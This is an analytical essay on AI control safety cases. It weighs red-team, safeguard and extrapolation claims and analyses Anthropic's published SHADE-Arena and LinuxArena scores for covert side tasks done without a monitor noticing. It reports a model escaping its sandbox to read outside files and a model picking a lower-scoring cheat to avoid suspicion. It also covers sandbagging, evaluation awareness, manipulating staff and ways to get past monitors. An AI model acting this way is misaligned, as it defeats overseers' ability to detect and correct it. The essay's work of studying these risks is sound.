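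No test can show that a 1% risk is acceptable. British safety regulation relies on a principle called "as low as reasonably practicable", which Feakins and colleagues recommend for AI. Under this principle, a company may stop reducing a risk once going further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. An estimate below 1% would not be enough by itself, because the company should still add a cheap safeguard if it would halve the risk.

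### Did the red team draw out the model's full ability?

Korbak's version of the red-team claim differs slightly, requiring the red team to be as effective in the test as a real scheming model would be in deployment. The red team therefore has to think of good strategies and build substitute models that carry them out well.

Evidence about the substitute models comes mainly from how the red team trained them. Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning the "gold standard" for showing that a model lacks an ability. In this method, the developer trains the model on human demonstrations of a task. If the model still can't do the task, it probably lacks the ability, at least to do it the way the demonstrators did. A failure of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successes, is weaker evidence because the model may never have had a success to reward.

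Evidence about the strategies has to come from the red team itself. According to AISI, a failed search for problems is trustworthy only if there are positive reasons to trust the search, such as a capable red team with good incentives. A safety case should therefore state who was on the red team, how long they had, what they knew about the safeguards and what they stood to gain by succeeding.

Korbak also requires the tasks to offer a good opportunity to cause the harm. One way to check is to run the same tasks with the safeguards switched off. If the red team still fails, its failures with the safeguards on are not evidence that the safeguards work.

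Someone also has to set the rules for the red team. In *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, Soto (2025) gives the example that the test would be too harsh if the red team trained a model to have an ability it clearly lacks. The red team also needs to know which of the company's models it may replace with hostile ones, and Soto says there is no clear line yet. If the red team has to leave a small model unchanged, the company is trusting that model, and the safety case should explain why that is reasonable. Soto, a researcher at AISI, suggests that an impartial "green team" should make these decisions and consult outside experts.

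If the red-team claim is false, the estimate may be too low by an unknown amount. More runs of the same test would not help, since they would only measure a weak red team more precisely. The test results alone may not reveal the problem, because a low success rate could mean either strong safeguards or a weak red team. A red team that is too strong is a less serious problem, because the estimate is then too high and the company may pay for safeguards it doesn't need.

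### Do the safeguards work as well in use?

Korbak's version of the safeguards claim is that the developer will deploy the same safeguards it tested. The developer can check most of this against its configuration records, but identical safeguards may perform worse in use. Suppose human reviewers catch 99% of the harmful actions they see during a two-week test, but only 97% after six months of routine work. The share they miss has tripled, although nobody has changed the safeguards. The developer therefore has to defend the stronger claim that the safeguards work at least as well in deployment as they did in the test.

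Soto gives two reasons why safeguards that work in a test might not work in real use. Even if the developer tests an exact copy of its production code, the agent's test tasks will probably differ from its real ones. Staff may also fail to carry out their part of the safeguards, through laziness or malice. Soto expects a misaligned AI to notice such lapses quickly and exploit them.

The evidence should include a comparison of the test tasks with the agent's real work, and records showing that each safeguard is running and that people are carrying out their assigned roles. Soto also recommends analysing whether the remaining safeguards would still hold if one of them failed. Without that analysis, the developer could be unable to tell whether its estimate still applies after a single failure.

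If the safeguards claim is false, the company is running a different system from the one it tested. The claim can become false long after the test, so a safety case that was sound when the company approved it may become unsound without anyone editing it. But this claim is probably the easiest of the three to check, because the company can inspect its own safeguards without discovering what a possibly hostile model is hiding.

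### Did the developer extrapolate conservatively?

A proxy deployment is normally much smaller than the real one, so the developer has to estimate how many tasks the agent will do, how many of them will offer an opportunity to cause a leak, and how the risks from those opportunities add up. Where the developer is unsure, it should choose the assumption that gives the higher risk.

Evidence for the extrapolation claim includes a forecast of how much the company will use the agent or, preferably, an enforced limit on that use. The developer should also allow for statistical uncertainty in the red team's success rate and justify any assumption that the opportunities are independent. Korbak expects that assumption to fail for more capable models, and suggests simulating a model that makes attempts at whatever rate serves it best.

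AISI's alignment team describes a similar problem in its work on training models to be honest. Learning theory usually treats a model's errors as randomly distributed, but a sufficiently advanced model might be able to choose where to make its errors. A 0.01% failure rate would then be much less reassuring, because the failures could all occur on the tasks where they do the most damage.

If the extrapolation claim is false because the company uses the agent more than it forecast, the error grows with use. Running twice as many agents as planned roughly doubles a small risk, even if the red team was excellent and the safeguards haven't changed. The company can correct this by returning to the planned level of use or redoing the calculation. If the mistake was to treat deliberate failures as random, limiting use alone would not make the estimate reliable.

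### How this compares with the five subclaims

Clymer and colleagues divide the argument differently. The steps they use for both inability and control come down to five subclaims:

1. A model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out the red team's strategies.
2. The model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning.
3. Fine-tuning reliably elicits the model's ability to do them.
4. The model will remain unable to do them throughout the period of use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
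5. The red team is sufficiently competitive with the model and its users at finding strategies.

Most of these have a counterpart in Korbak's argument.

| Subclaim | Closest part of Korbak's argument | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proxy tasks | The red-team and extrapolation claims | Korbak's tasks have to imitate the agent's real work, so that the developer can extrapolate from them. |
| 2. Fine-tuning | The red team's success rate | Clymer and colleagues require the model to fail, while Korbak allows a low rate of success. |
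| 3. Elicitation | The red-team claim | There is little difference. |
| 4. Stability over time | None directly | Korbak's safeguards claim is about changes to the safeguards, not to the model. |
| 5. Competitiveness | The red-team claim | Clymer and colleagues also treat users as possible adversaries. |

Clymer and colleagues wrote the five subclaims for inability arguments, so none of them covers whether the safeguards in use match the ones tested. Elsewhere in their framework, they do ask developers to justify assumptions about the deployment setting. But a developer that worked only through the subclaims could test a monitoring system thoroughly and never have to show that it was switched on in deployment.

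The five subclaims also have no step for extrapolation, because they treat ability as yes or no. Even one success by a fine-tuned model on a proxy task would count against the second subclaim. In Korbak's argument, the same success would raise the estimated risk, which might still be below 1%. Korbak's approach seems more realistic for a model capable enough to need control measures, since a good red team will probably succeed occasionally.

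Korbak's argument lacks a separate claim that the model's abilities will stay the same. An agent that remembers its past tasks may learn more about the company's systems as it works, and better scaffolding can suddenly make it more capable. The safeguards claim could be read as covering these gains, because the same safeguards work less well against a stronger model, but a developer that checked only whether the safeguards had changed would miss them. Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's abilities during use, or forecasting them and showing a comfortable margin of safety.

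Korbak's three claims also leave out the security of the model's weights and the possibility of a hostile user. An estimate based only on a scheming agent would not cover the risk of an employee deliberately using the agent to leak the secrets. A developer writing a real safety case could start with the three claims, because they produce a number the developer can compare with its limit, and then add claims about stability, secure weights and hostile users.

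### What a sketch can establish

The sketch shows how the argument would work, but it doesn't show that any real model is safe. The conclusion follows if the three claims are true and the estimated risk is acceptable. Only a model's developer, or someone with similar access, can collect the evidence needed to tell whether the claims are true of that model. A developer that cites the sketch in support of its own model still has to provide all of this evidence.

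When AISI announced its programme of safety case sketches in August 2024, it said that anyone writing a safety case for much more advanced models would have to assume the results of future experiments or the availability of new methods. It did not expect that year's sketches to inspire high confidence, but it wanted its researchers to go into detail, even where they had to guess, because it is easier to find holes in a detailed argument. For a control argument, the details include where the company will use the model, what kinds of safeguards it has, and what the red team is allowed to do.

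A sketch full of guessed details may not apply to another company's system, so AISI also writes templates. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a template as a rough argument that a developer can fill in for its own system. In February 2025, a month after the control sketch appeared, they still did not know three things that Korbak's argument depends on: how to specify the main claim, how to quantify confidence in the arguments, and how far evaluation results would generalise.

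A sketch can also be useful because it is incomplete. The alignment team at AISI uses sketches to find gaps in proposed safety methods, turns the gaps into well-defined research problems, and looks for specialists in other fields whom it can fund to solve them.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers argue for safety only once a system is finished, and they extend this objection to AISI's sketches. The objection partly holds for Korbak's example, which assumes that the agent has access to the company's secrets. Safety engineers try first to eliminate a hazard, so they would probably start by asking whether the agent needs that access. Some tasks may not require it, and removing it could reduce the risk by more than any improvement in monitoring.

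### How AISI has revised the argument

The January sketch was for roughly human-level systems. AISI's April 2025 follow-up, *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, describes how the safety case might change as models improve. It introduces a scale of "AI control levels", from models that cannot scheme competently to models vastly better at it than people. Each new model is usually only slightly more capable than the last, so a developer could revise its existing safety case for each release. Korbak expects the case to rely at first mainly on tests of what the model cannot do, and more on control evaluations as models improve.

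The follow-up also changes the standard for the red team. Researchers had mostly designed control measures to withstand the best attacks known to humans, which AISI considers unnecessarily expensive for models that could not carry out those attacks. It proposes a red team only a little stronger than the model, given the model's limitations. Cheaper safeguards are more likely to be adopted, but the developer must then know accurately what the model cannot do and defend that inability claim as part of its control argument. If the model is hiding an ability, the red team may be too weak and the estimate too low.

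AISI also concluded that existing control methods would not be enough for models at the top of the scale. The following month it published a different kind of sketch, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), about a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside a company. Its main argument, from trustworthiness, is that training through debate has made the system honest. The argument still depends partly on safeguards, because it assumes the system's environment is secure enough for the work to be low-stakes. It also includes a claim that the system's behaviour will stay similar during deployment, much like the stability subclaim that Korbak's argument lacks.

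By late October 2026, AISI had not announced a newer control safety case on its blog. It had begun testing safeguards that companies use, and in July it published early lessons from red-teaming frontier AI companies' internal monitors. A developer could use such results as evidence for the red-team claim, particularly if AISI's testers found strategies that the developer's own staff had missed.

Developers may also have to make safety cases earlier. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge while a model is still in development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation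 would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI describes that as an "aspirational north star". Korbak's argument would need substantial changes for this purpose, because a model in training can gain abilities after the red team has tested it.

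## Test the claim with a red team and read the numbers

In Korbak's argument, the estimated risk comes from the red team's success rate. A reader needs to know how the developer ran the test before relying on that number.

### How a control evaluation works

In Korbak's sketch, the red team plays the adversary, using substitute models. Anthropic often uses a simpler design, in which the model under test plays the adversary. It publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one such test, SHADE-Arena. Each task pairs a long, ordinary piece of work with a harmful side task. Anthropic instructs the model to do both without looking suspicious to a monitor, a second AI model that reads the record of the whole run and scores how suspicious it is.

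Because the model is following instructions, the test measures what it can do, not what it would choose to do. That suits the narrow claim, which assumes that the model tries to defeat its safeguards.

The side task is a harmless stand-in for the real harm, like Clymer and colleagues' proxy tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) also uses LinuxArena, a test that Redwood Research developed with EquiStamp. In this test, the model does software or administrative work on a Linux machine, and the side task might be to copy out a credential or weaken a firewall rule.

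A good stand-in requires the same skills as the real harm and faces the same safeguards. If it is harder than the real harm, the score will be too low. Anthropic suspects its own tests may be too hard because the secret instruction is in the prompt, where the model can easily repeat it, whereas a model with a hidden aim of its own would have no such text to repeat.

The test environment also has to keep the stand-in from doing harm. While an external partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

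The developer must then define what counts as a successful attack. In SHADE-Arena, the adversary succeeds only if it completes the harmful side task and keeps the monitor's suspicion score below a threshold.

This definition is too lenient for some harms. The monitor flags a run only after reading all of it, and by then a leaked secret may already be public. If nothing blocks the action and nobody can undo it, the figure that matters is how often the model completes the side task, flagged or not. Anthropic reports that in an earlier version of the Linux test, Mythos Preview completed the side task for roughly 35% of randomly chosen task pairs (69 of about 200). A developer that monitors only after the fact should publish this rate as well as the undetected one.

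A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent work. In the April tests, the monitor flagged about 2% of runs in which the model was only doing its ordinary job. At that rate, a company with 50,000 agent runs a day would have to look into about 1,000 false alarms a day. If its staff would raise the threshold to reduce that number, a test at the lower threshold overstates the protection the company will have.

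### What a series of failures can establish

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and any higher rate would make the result less likely still. The developer can therefore give about 1% as a 95% upper bound on the rate. In general, for *n* attempts without a success, the bound *p* is the solution of:

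(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A single success in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%. The calculation does not account for strategies that nobody on the red team thought of.

A model that misbehaved rarely enough could pass every test before release, so Anthropic checks whether its models can act at a chosen low rate. It asked Mythos Preview to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time. Without hints about how to do this, the model took the action in none of 4,000 runs, when a 1% rate would have produced about 40 cases. The same rule gives an upper bound of about 0.075% on the model's true rate under those conditions, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for missing the target.

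These calculations are most likely to go wrong in assuming that the runs are independent. Anthropic's SHADE-Arena scores for June and September are averages over 24 tasks. A hundred runs of each task would give 2,400 runs but still only 24 situations. An average of about 4% could mean that the model succeeds 4% of the time on every task, or that it always succeeds on one task and never on the other 23. In the second case, a hostile model that could recognise its opportunity would succeed every time.

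Anthropic looked for this pattern in April by telling Mythos Preview to attempt only the side tasks it was confident it could complete unnoticed. With the most effective prompt, the model attempted only one SHADE-Arena task and completed it undetected in about 35% of attempts. The same prompt lowered its success rate per attempt on the Linux test, so the SHADE-Arena result may have been a coincidence. Even so, a reader should ask for the worst task's score as well as the average.

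The margins of error need the same care. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 calculates them by resampling the tasks, which accounts for how few there are. The September card resamples the attempts instead, so its margins reflect luck in the attempts but not how much the score might have changed with a different 24 tasks.

### From a success rate to a total risk

Suppose the true rate is 1% per attempt, the upper bound from the 300 failures. If the model makes 100 attempts and nobody responds to the ones the monitor detects, the chance of at least one success is:

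1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 50% chance of a detection that ends the attempts. The remaining 49% fail unnoticed, and the model tries again. By Clymer and colleagues' formula, the total chance of success is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50) ≈ 2%

The model is equally good at the harmful task in both cases. The risk falls from 63% to 2% because somebody stops the model when the monitor catches it. A developer that wants to use the lower figure needs evidence about its staff as well as its monitor, such as records showing that people read the alerts and have the authority to shut the model down.

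They also have to be quick. An AI company may run many copies of a model at once, and 20 of them could make an attempt before anyone reads the first alert. The chance that at least one succeeds would then be about 18%. The monitor would almost certainly have caught some of the 20, but too late to stop the others.

The formula requires the share of attempts that the monitor catches, which a reader can't work out from the undetected success rate alone. For one set of experiments in April, Anthropic published three rates, which together are much more useful than a single score: how often the model completed the side task, how often the monitor flagged the run, and how often the model completed the task without a flag.

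### Why testing cannot establish one in ten million

Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year for an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Suppose the model makes only one attempt a year and every success would cause such an event. A developer then needs about 300 straight failures to support a limit of 1%, 3,000 to support 0.1%, and 30 million to support one in ten million. If the model might make 100 attempts a year with no response to detection, each attempt must have less than a one in a billion chance of success, and the developer needs about three billion straight failures.

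The 30 million runs would have to be independent samples of what a hostile model might do in real use, and nobody knows how to draw such samples. A rich company could perhaps automate that many runs, but running the same few dozen tasks a million times each would not meet this requirement.

Doubts about the test itself are a bigger obstacle. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the result is invalid, perhaps because the model held back or someone set up the monitor differently in production. Suppose also that the annual risk would be 1% in that case. This possibility alone adds an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.01), a hundred times the limit, and more runs of the test would not reduce it.

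If tests show that the model has at most a 1% chance per year of defeating its safeguards, the developer still needs other evidence to reduce the risk by a factor of 100,000 and meet a limit of one in ten million. Some of that reduction might come from the chance that the model never tries, which is an argument from trustworthiness. Some might also come from the chance that a defeated safeguard does not lead to 1,000 deaths, but that depends on hospitals, governments and much else that a red team does not test. It would be more honest to defend a looser limit than to cite one in ten million alongside a few hundred runs.

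### The scores Anthropic has published

Anthropic published three sets of SHADE-Arena scores between April and September 2026. In every row below, the monitor could read the reasoning the model wrote before acting. Anthropic's monitors can also do this when Anthropic staff use the model.

| System card | Model tested | Monitor | Prompt | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Below 1% |
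| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0–3% |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 4–5% |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Near zero |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Optimised | 9.2% |
| September | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best of those tried | 16–17% |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best of those tried | 16–17% |

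Anthropic also ran the test with the model's reasoning hidden from the monitor and treats those scores as an upper bound. In June, Mythos Preview scored 15.5% and Mythos 5 scored 14.4%. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored about 25%, slightly below Mythos Preview.

On LinuxArena, which Anthropic considers closer to its real use of the models, Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in about 13% of attempts when it could reason at length before acting (extended thinking) and in about 22% when it could not. Both rates were the highest of any model the company had released by then. In June, Mythos 5 had scored zero on an earlier version of the test when the monitor reasoned before giving its verdict.

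The 13% success rate in LinuxArena is too high for a developer whose limit is 1%, even though, as Anthropic points out, a large majority of the attempts failed. If the monitor were the only safeguard, a single attempt would carry 13 times the permitted risk, so an inability claim for a model like this can't rest on the monitor alone.

The scores don't show that the claim is false either, because they cover only one safeguard. A real attempt might also have to get past human review and access restrictions. The side tasks also don't closely match the harms Anthropic worries about most. In its April risk assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that none of its tests directly measured tasks such as covertly copying out a model's weights or undermining safety research, which limited its confidence in predicting how often a model would succeed at them.

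Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer model on 9 November, so the September scores are for its predecessor. A developer using Mythos 5.2 would need scores for that model.

### When the test has changed

Mythos Preview appears twice in the table, with scores of 4–5% and 16–17%. Between the two tests, Anthropic upgraded the monitor and gave it the prompt the company uses to monitor its own agents. It also ran an automated search for the prompts that made models most successful, tried every prompt on every model, and reported each model's best result.

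Anthropic does not separate the effects of these changes. A better monitor should have lowered the score, so the search for prompts probably explains most of the rise. But the new monitor, though a more capable model, may have been worse at this job.

Readers can't treat scores from different system cards as a trend. Much of the rise from near zero for Mythos 5 in June to 16–17% for Mythos 5.1 in September may come from changes in the test rather than greater ability. The September card allows a fairer comparison because Anthropic reran the older models under the new conditions. On SHADE-Arena, Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as Mythos Preview when the monitor could read their reasoning. On LinuxArena, it scored higher than every earlier model tested.

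Reporting the best result for each model is right for a safety case, because a hostile model would also use its best strategy. This slightly favours lucky runs, but a developer could correct for that by choosing the prompt on one set of runs and measuring the score on another.

### When the red team has not drawn out the full ability

The rise in Mythos Preview's score also suggests that elicitation can underestimate what a model can do. In April, Anthropic's staff wrote and refined prompts by hand but did not significantly improve the overall score. Anthropic took this and other checks as evidence that the score was "close to Claude Mythos Preview's prompt-elicited ceiling". Five months later, the same model scored three to four times as high. Unless the new monitor caused the increase, the ceiling was well above the April estimate, and Anthropic had not found the prompts that would reach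 it.

The Mythos 5 test is a clearer example, because Anthropic kept the monitor the same and changed only the prompt. With the standard prompt, the monitor caught the model on essentially every attempt, mostly because the model mentioned the side task in reasoning that the monitor could read. With an optimised prompt, the rate at which the model completed the side task undetected rose from near zero to 9.2%. Anthropic concluded that the first score underestimated the model's ability.

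Anthropic also fine-tuned Mythos 5 on records of successful runs from the Linux test. This helped less than the better prompt, and it made the model decline the side task more often. A developer that had tried only this kind of fine-tuning would therefore have underestimated what the model could do. The result doesn't refute Clymer and colleagues, whose "gold standard" involves demonstrations of the task itself, because Anthropic deliberately kept the SHADE-Arena tasks out of the training.

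Elicitation can also go too far. Anthropic expects that training a model directly against a monitor that reads its reasoning would make the model unrealistically good at the test. The developer has to decide how much practice a hostile model could plausibly have had. I expect reasonable people to differ on this, so the safety case should give the scores with and without the extra training.

### When the model is unwilling

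A model that refuses the side task gets the same score as one that tries and fails, so a developer should report how often the model attempted it.

In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 attempted the side task in nearly every run and was the only model tested that never refused when using extended thinking, so reluctance did not explain its near-zero score. The model also did about as well as Mythos Preview when its reasoning was hidden from the monitor, which ruled out a general lack of skill. The score depended on what the model happened to write in its reasoning, and a different prompt was enough to change that.

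Mythos Preview refused some tasks in April, particularly those involving weapons, data theft and disabling monitoring. Anthropic checked whether the refusals had lowered the model's score. None of the models it tested had undetected success on the tasks that Mythos Preview refused, and a version of Mythos Preview without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests did slightly worse overall. Both results suggest that the refusals were not hiding much ability.

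A model can attempt a side task more often yet succeed less. As Anthropic let Opus 4.6 reason more, the model attempted the side task more often, in over 90% of runs at the highest setting. But its undetected success rate fell to zero because the monitor had more reasoning to read.

### When the model may be holding back

Sandbagging is harder to rule out than refusal because a model would not announce it. A hostile model would have an obvious motive to do badly on a test of whether it can get past a monitor. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably tell that the hidden-task tests were tests.

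Anthropic still considered sandbagging unlikely, partly because scores had risen plausibly from one generation of models to the next. A model would have struggled to fake a result that fit the trend, especially without writing about it. This argument weakened in June, when the more capable Mythos 5 scored near zero and ended the steady rise, though Anthropic had a good explanation for the drop.

Anthropic also looks for sandbagging in transcripts of its tests for dangerous abilities. In April it had another model grade 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher checked the 20 most suspicious transcripts or excerpts. In one, Mythos Preview had found several ways to cheat on a task and chose a lower-scoring one because a near-perfect result might look suspicious. Anthropic did not consider this a central case of sandbagging, since the model was apparently trying to hide its cheating, not its ability.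 Still, the model lowered its own score to avoid suspicion, which is much of what a sandbagging model would need to do.

The September review covered 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1 and a version of it trained to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic saw no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. By the rule for zero successes, that puts an upper bound of about 0.4% on sandbagging that the grader could recognise, but no bound on sandbagging that leaves no trace in the text. The transcripts came from biology and cybersecurity tests, so they are only indirect evidence about the hidden-task scores.

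Models now often seem to recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic used tools for reading a model's internal states. An AI judge found signs that the model thought it was being tested, and that this affected one of its choices, in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how much the models' behaviour changed, or in which direction.

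In a hidden-task test, it is crucial to know whether the score is too high or too low. A model that thinks the exercise is a game might try harder than it would in a real attempt, which would make the score too high and the safety case cautious. If the model holds back, the score is too low, and repeating the test doesn't correct it.

Korbak's substitute models partly get around this problem, because the red team can train them to attack and check that they do. But finding a good enough substitute is difficult. If the model under suspicion is the company's most capable, a substitute built from an older model may be too weak, and one built from the same model may hold back in the same way.

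## Examine what is assumed about attack strategies

Suppose a red team tries 40 strategies against a developer's safeguards, and the best of them works 3% of the time. The developer can treat 3% as an upper bound on the risk per attempt only if the model has no better strategy. The model's strategy can be one the red team never tested, as long as it wouldn't work more often than that. An untested strategy that would work 2% of the time is within that bound, but if the model has one that would work 20% of the time, the 3% figure is far too low.

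The test therefore gives an upper bound on one condition:

best success rate among the strategies the red team tried ≥ best success rate among the strategies open to the model

The developer can measure the left side but not the right, so it has to argue that the condition holds.

The argument gets harder to make once the developer starts fixing the weaknesses it finds. Suppose it closes off all 40 strategies, repeats the test and sees no successes. That result shows that the repairs work, but it is little evidence about a 41st strategy. Anthropic's August risk report lists eight pathways to harm and explains why each is under control. In a review of the report, thezvi objects that such a list counts for much only if it is a "held out test set", meaning cases that the developer did not have in mind when it built its defences. As a partial remedy, Balesni and colleagues suggest limiting what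 the people who build the safeguards learn about successful attacks. Those people then have to make repairs that work against more than the examples they have seen, which will probably take longer.

The condition rests on four assumptions: that the red team is as inventive as the model, that the red team's tasks represent the real strategies, that the model gains no decisive ability during use, and that the monitor does not fail together with the model.

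### The red team's inventiveness

Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will always miss some attack strategies, and ask only that it be "sufficiently competitive" with the model and its users at finding them. Balesni and colleagues want the team to be better than the model at subverting the safeguards, but say they know of no reliable way to demonstrate this.

They still thought the assumption was plausible for the models of 2024, for largely the same reasons as Clymer and colleagues. Testers have private knowledge of the safeguards and can get help from AI systems. They can also fail, adjust and try again, whereas a model that fails will usually be caught.

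Repeated tries can make up for a large difference in talent. Suppose one in 50 of the testers' ideas would expose a weakness, compared with one in 10 of the model's. Testers who try 100 ideas have about an 87% chance of finding a weakness (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), while a model that has to stop after one failure has a 10% chance. But this calculation assumes that both sides could have the same ideas, and the model may think of some attacks that the testers never would, however many tries they get.

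All three advantages shrink when the model works inside the company. A model that writes most of a company's code may well have read the software that monitors it, or written some of it, so the testers' knowledge may no longer be private. Balesni and colleagues recommend keeping details of the safeguards from the model and preventing its copies from sharing what they learn. A developer that claims its testers know things the model doesn't should be able to show which parts of its codebase the model can open.

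The model may also get more tries than the argument allows for. Balesni and colleagues write that in some designs, the system automatically replaces a suspicious output without anyone investigating. Many failed attempts could then go unnoticed for a long time.

The AI assistants Balesni and colleagues have in mind are trusted but weaker than the model, so they narrow the gap but may not close it. The developer could also ask the suspect model for ideas, but a hostile model would withhold its best ones. Its suggestions are still useful because the testers can check whether each one works. If it suggests nothing useful, that is weak evidence that no better strategy exists. Automated help does seem to matter in practice, since an automated search for prompts probably explains most of the rise in Mythos Preview's score between April and September.

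Inventiveness also depends on motivation. A tester who finds a serious flaw may delay a launch that colleagues want. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying testers more for finding bigger flaws, using outsiders, and not tying testers' pay to the company's success, for example through stock options.

### Plans that no tester imagined

Clymer and colleagues think a developer could defend the claim that its red team is competitive with the model for moderately capable systems. They doubt it could do so for systems whose work people cannot reliably evaluate, such as one that produces thousands of pages of specialised research a day. A system with superhuman output might also produce superhuman plans for evading its safeguards, including some the red team never considered.

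The paper answers its own objection in a footnote. A model has to do the company's work, so it cannot spend all its computing on planning evasion. It could therefore be superhuman at that work and still not think enough about evasion to beat a red team that works only on that.

Suppose a red team of five people works full time for ten weeks, about 2,000 hours. The company's copies of the model do the equivalent of a million hours of work over the same period, and 0.1% of that could go into planning evasion without anyone noticing. That gives the model 1,000 hours, half as many as the testers have. The hours are also spread across thousands of separate tasks, and unless the copies share a memory, no copy can build on what another has worked out.

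The reply weakens as the company uses the model more. At ten million hours of use, the same 0.1% is 10,000 hours, five times the red team's effort. The reply also assumes that an hour of the model's thought is worth an hour of a tester's, which is the point in dispute. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the reply extends.

The 0.1% figure is also somewhat circular. It is low only if something limits how much the model can plan unnoticed, usually a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. That monitor is one of the safeguards being tested. It also does not protect against harm that requires no written planning, so *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires a separate safety case for any route to catastrophe that does not involve reasoning the monitor can read.

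### When the model matches human experts

The assumption may fail even if the model is not superhuman. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) adapt Korbak's argument to the risk that a model inside an AI company manipulates the staff. Their version requires the red team's attacks to be at least as strong as any the model could carry out, and they argue that this becomes hard to justify once the model is about as capable as human experts. At that point the testers are no longer more skilled than the model, so any advantage they have must come from what they know, how often they can try and what help they get.

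Dassanayake and colleagues did not think the models of 2025 could carry out an advanced manipulation campaign. But they cite an experiment on a simpler form of persuasion, in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, outperformed people in 64% of structured debates when it had a little personal information about its opponents. Winning a debate is much easier than misleading a colleague for months, but the result suggests models may match experts in one skill long before they match them in another. A developer should therefore compare the model and the red team separately for each kind of strategy.

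By 2026, models were much closer to people in research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company's test of whether a model could replace its researchers leaves out the easier problems. Model 2 solved 62.8% of what the staff had solved, so the staff were still ahead.

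Finding out why a complicated system misbehaves is probably good preparation for finding its weaknesses, although the skills differ. A high score on research tasks doesn't prove that a model could out-plan its testers, but it removes the easiest reason for believing that it couldn't, which was that the testers were plainly better engineers. Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could test a model's ability to plan and, if it did poorly, argue that it was unlikely to devise strategies the red team had missed. A developer whose model runs long research projects would struggle to make that argument.

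The developer could compare the model and the testers directly by giving both the same planning exercise against an isolated copy of the safeguards. If the model did better, the assumption would be false. If it did worse, the developer would have learned less, because the model might have held back.

A developer that can no longer defend the assumption has no obvious alternative. Dassanayake and colleagues expect safety cases for such systems to rest on trustworthiness, but they also say current evidence is insufficient to establish it for highly capable models. The developer is left with less attractive options, such as reducing the model's access or defending a looser limit on the risk.

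### Whether the tasks match the real strategies

Even a very skilled red team can only report on the tasks it runs. Balesni and colleagues say that no agreed procedure exists for ensuring that a list of threats is complete. They also expect the gap between tests and real use to grow as models take on more complex work, because long projects involving many people are hard to imitate in tests.

Manipulation is one example of a strategy missing from the list. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that research on control had mostly dealt with harm done through the code an agent writes. A red team that used only coding tasks could therefore report a very low attack success rate without testing whether the model could manipulate an employee.

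Adding the missing tasks also creates problems. For the result to be an upper bound, the people who stand in for the staff must be at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee. Suppose 1% of a company's staff are unusually susceptible, and the red team tests 50 employees at random. The sample has only about a 40% chance of including at least one of the susceptible staff (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), whereas a model that works with everyone will interact with all of them. Volunteers who know the purpose of the study may also be more guarded than they would be on an ordinary working day. Some kinds of manipulation would be unethical to try on volunteers, so Dassanayake and colleagues expect that another AI system would have to replace them. The developer would then have to show that this system is no harder to manipulate than a person.

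The test may also cover only some of the safeguards. Anthropic corrected its April risk assessment to clarify that it had red-teamed only one key component of a system that monitors training. A good result for one component doesn't rule out strategies that involve the others.

### Abilities gained during use

A model can also improve after the red team has finished. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that at first cannot develop a biological weapon, but keeps training on its conversations and works out the missing steps after hundreds of exchanges with biology professors. For the narrow claim, what the model learns about its safeguards would matter most.

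A gain is decisive if it makes the model's best strategy better than the red team's. Suppose that at the time of the test, the red team's best strategy works 3% of the time and the model's would work 1% of the time. If the model's rate grows by a tenth each month, it will take nearly a year to pass 3%. If the red team's best strategy had worked only 1.5% of the time, the model would pass it in a little over four months. A stronger red team therefore gives the developer more time as well as a better estimate. But abilities do not always grow smoothly, and one improvement in scaffolding could close the gap in a day.

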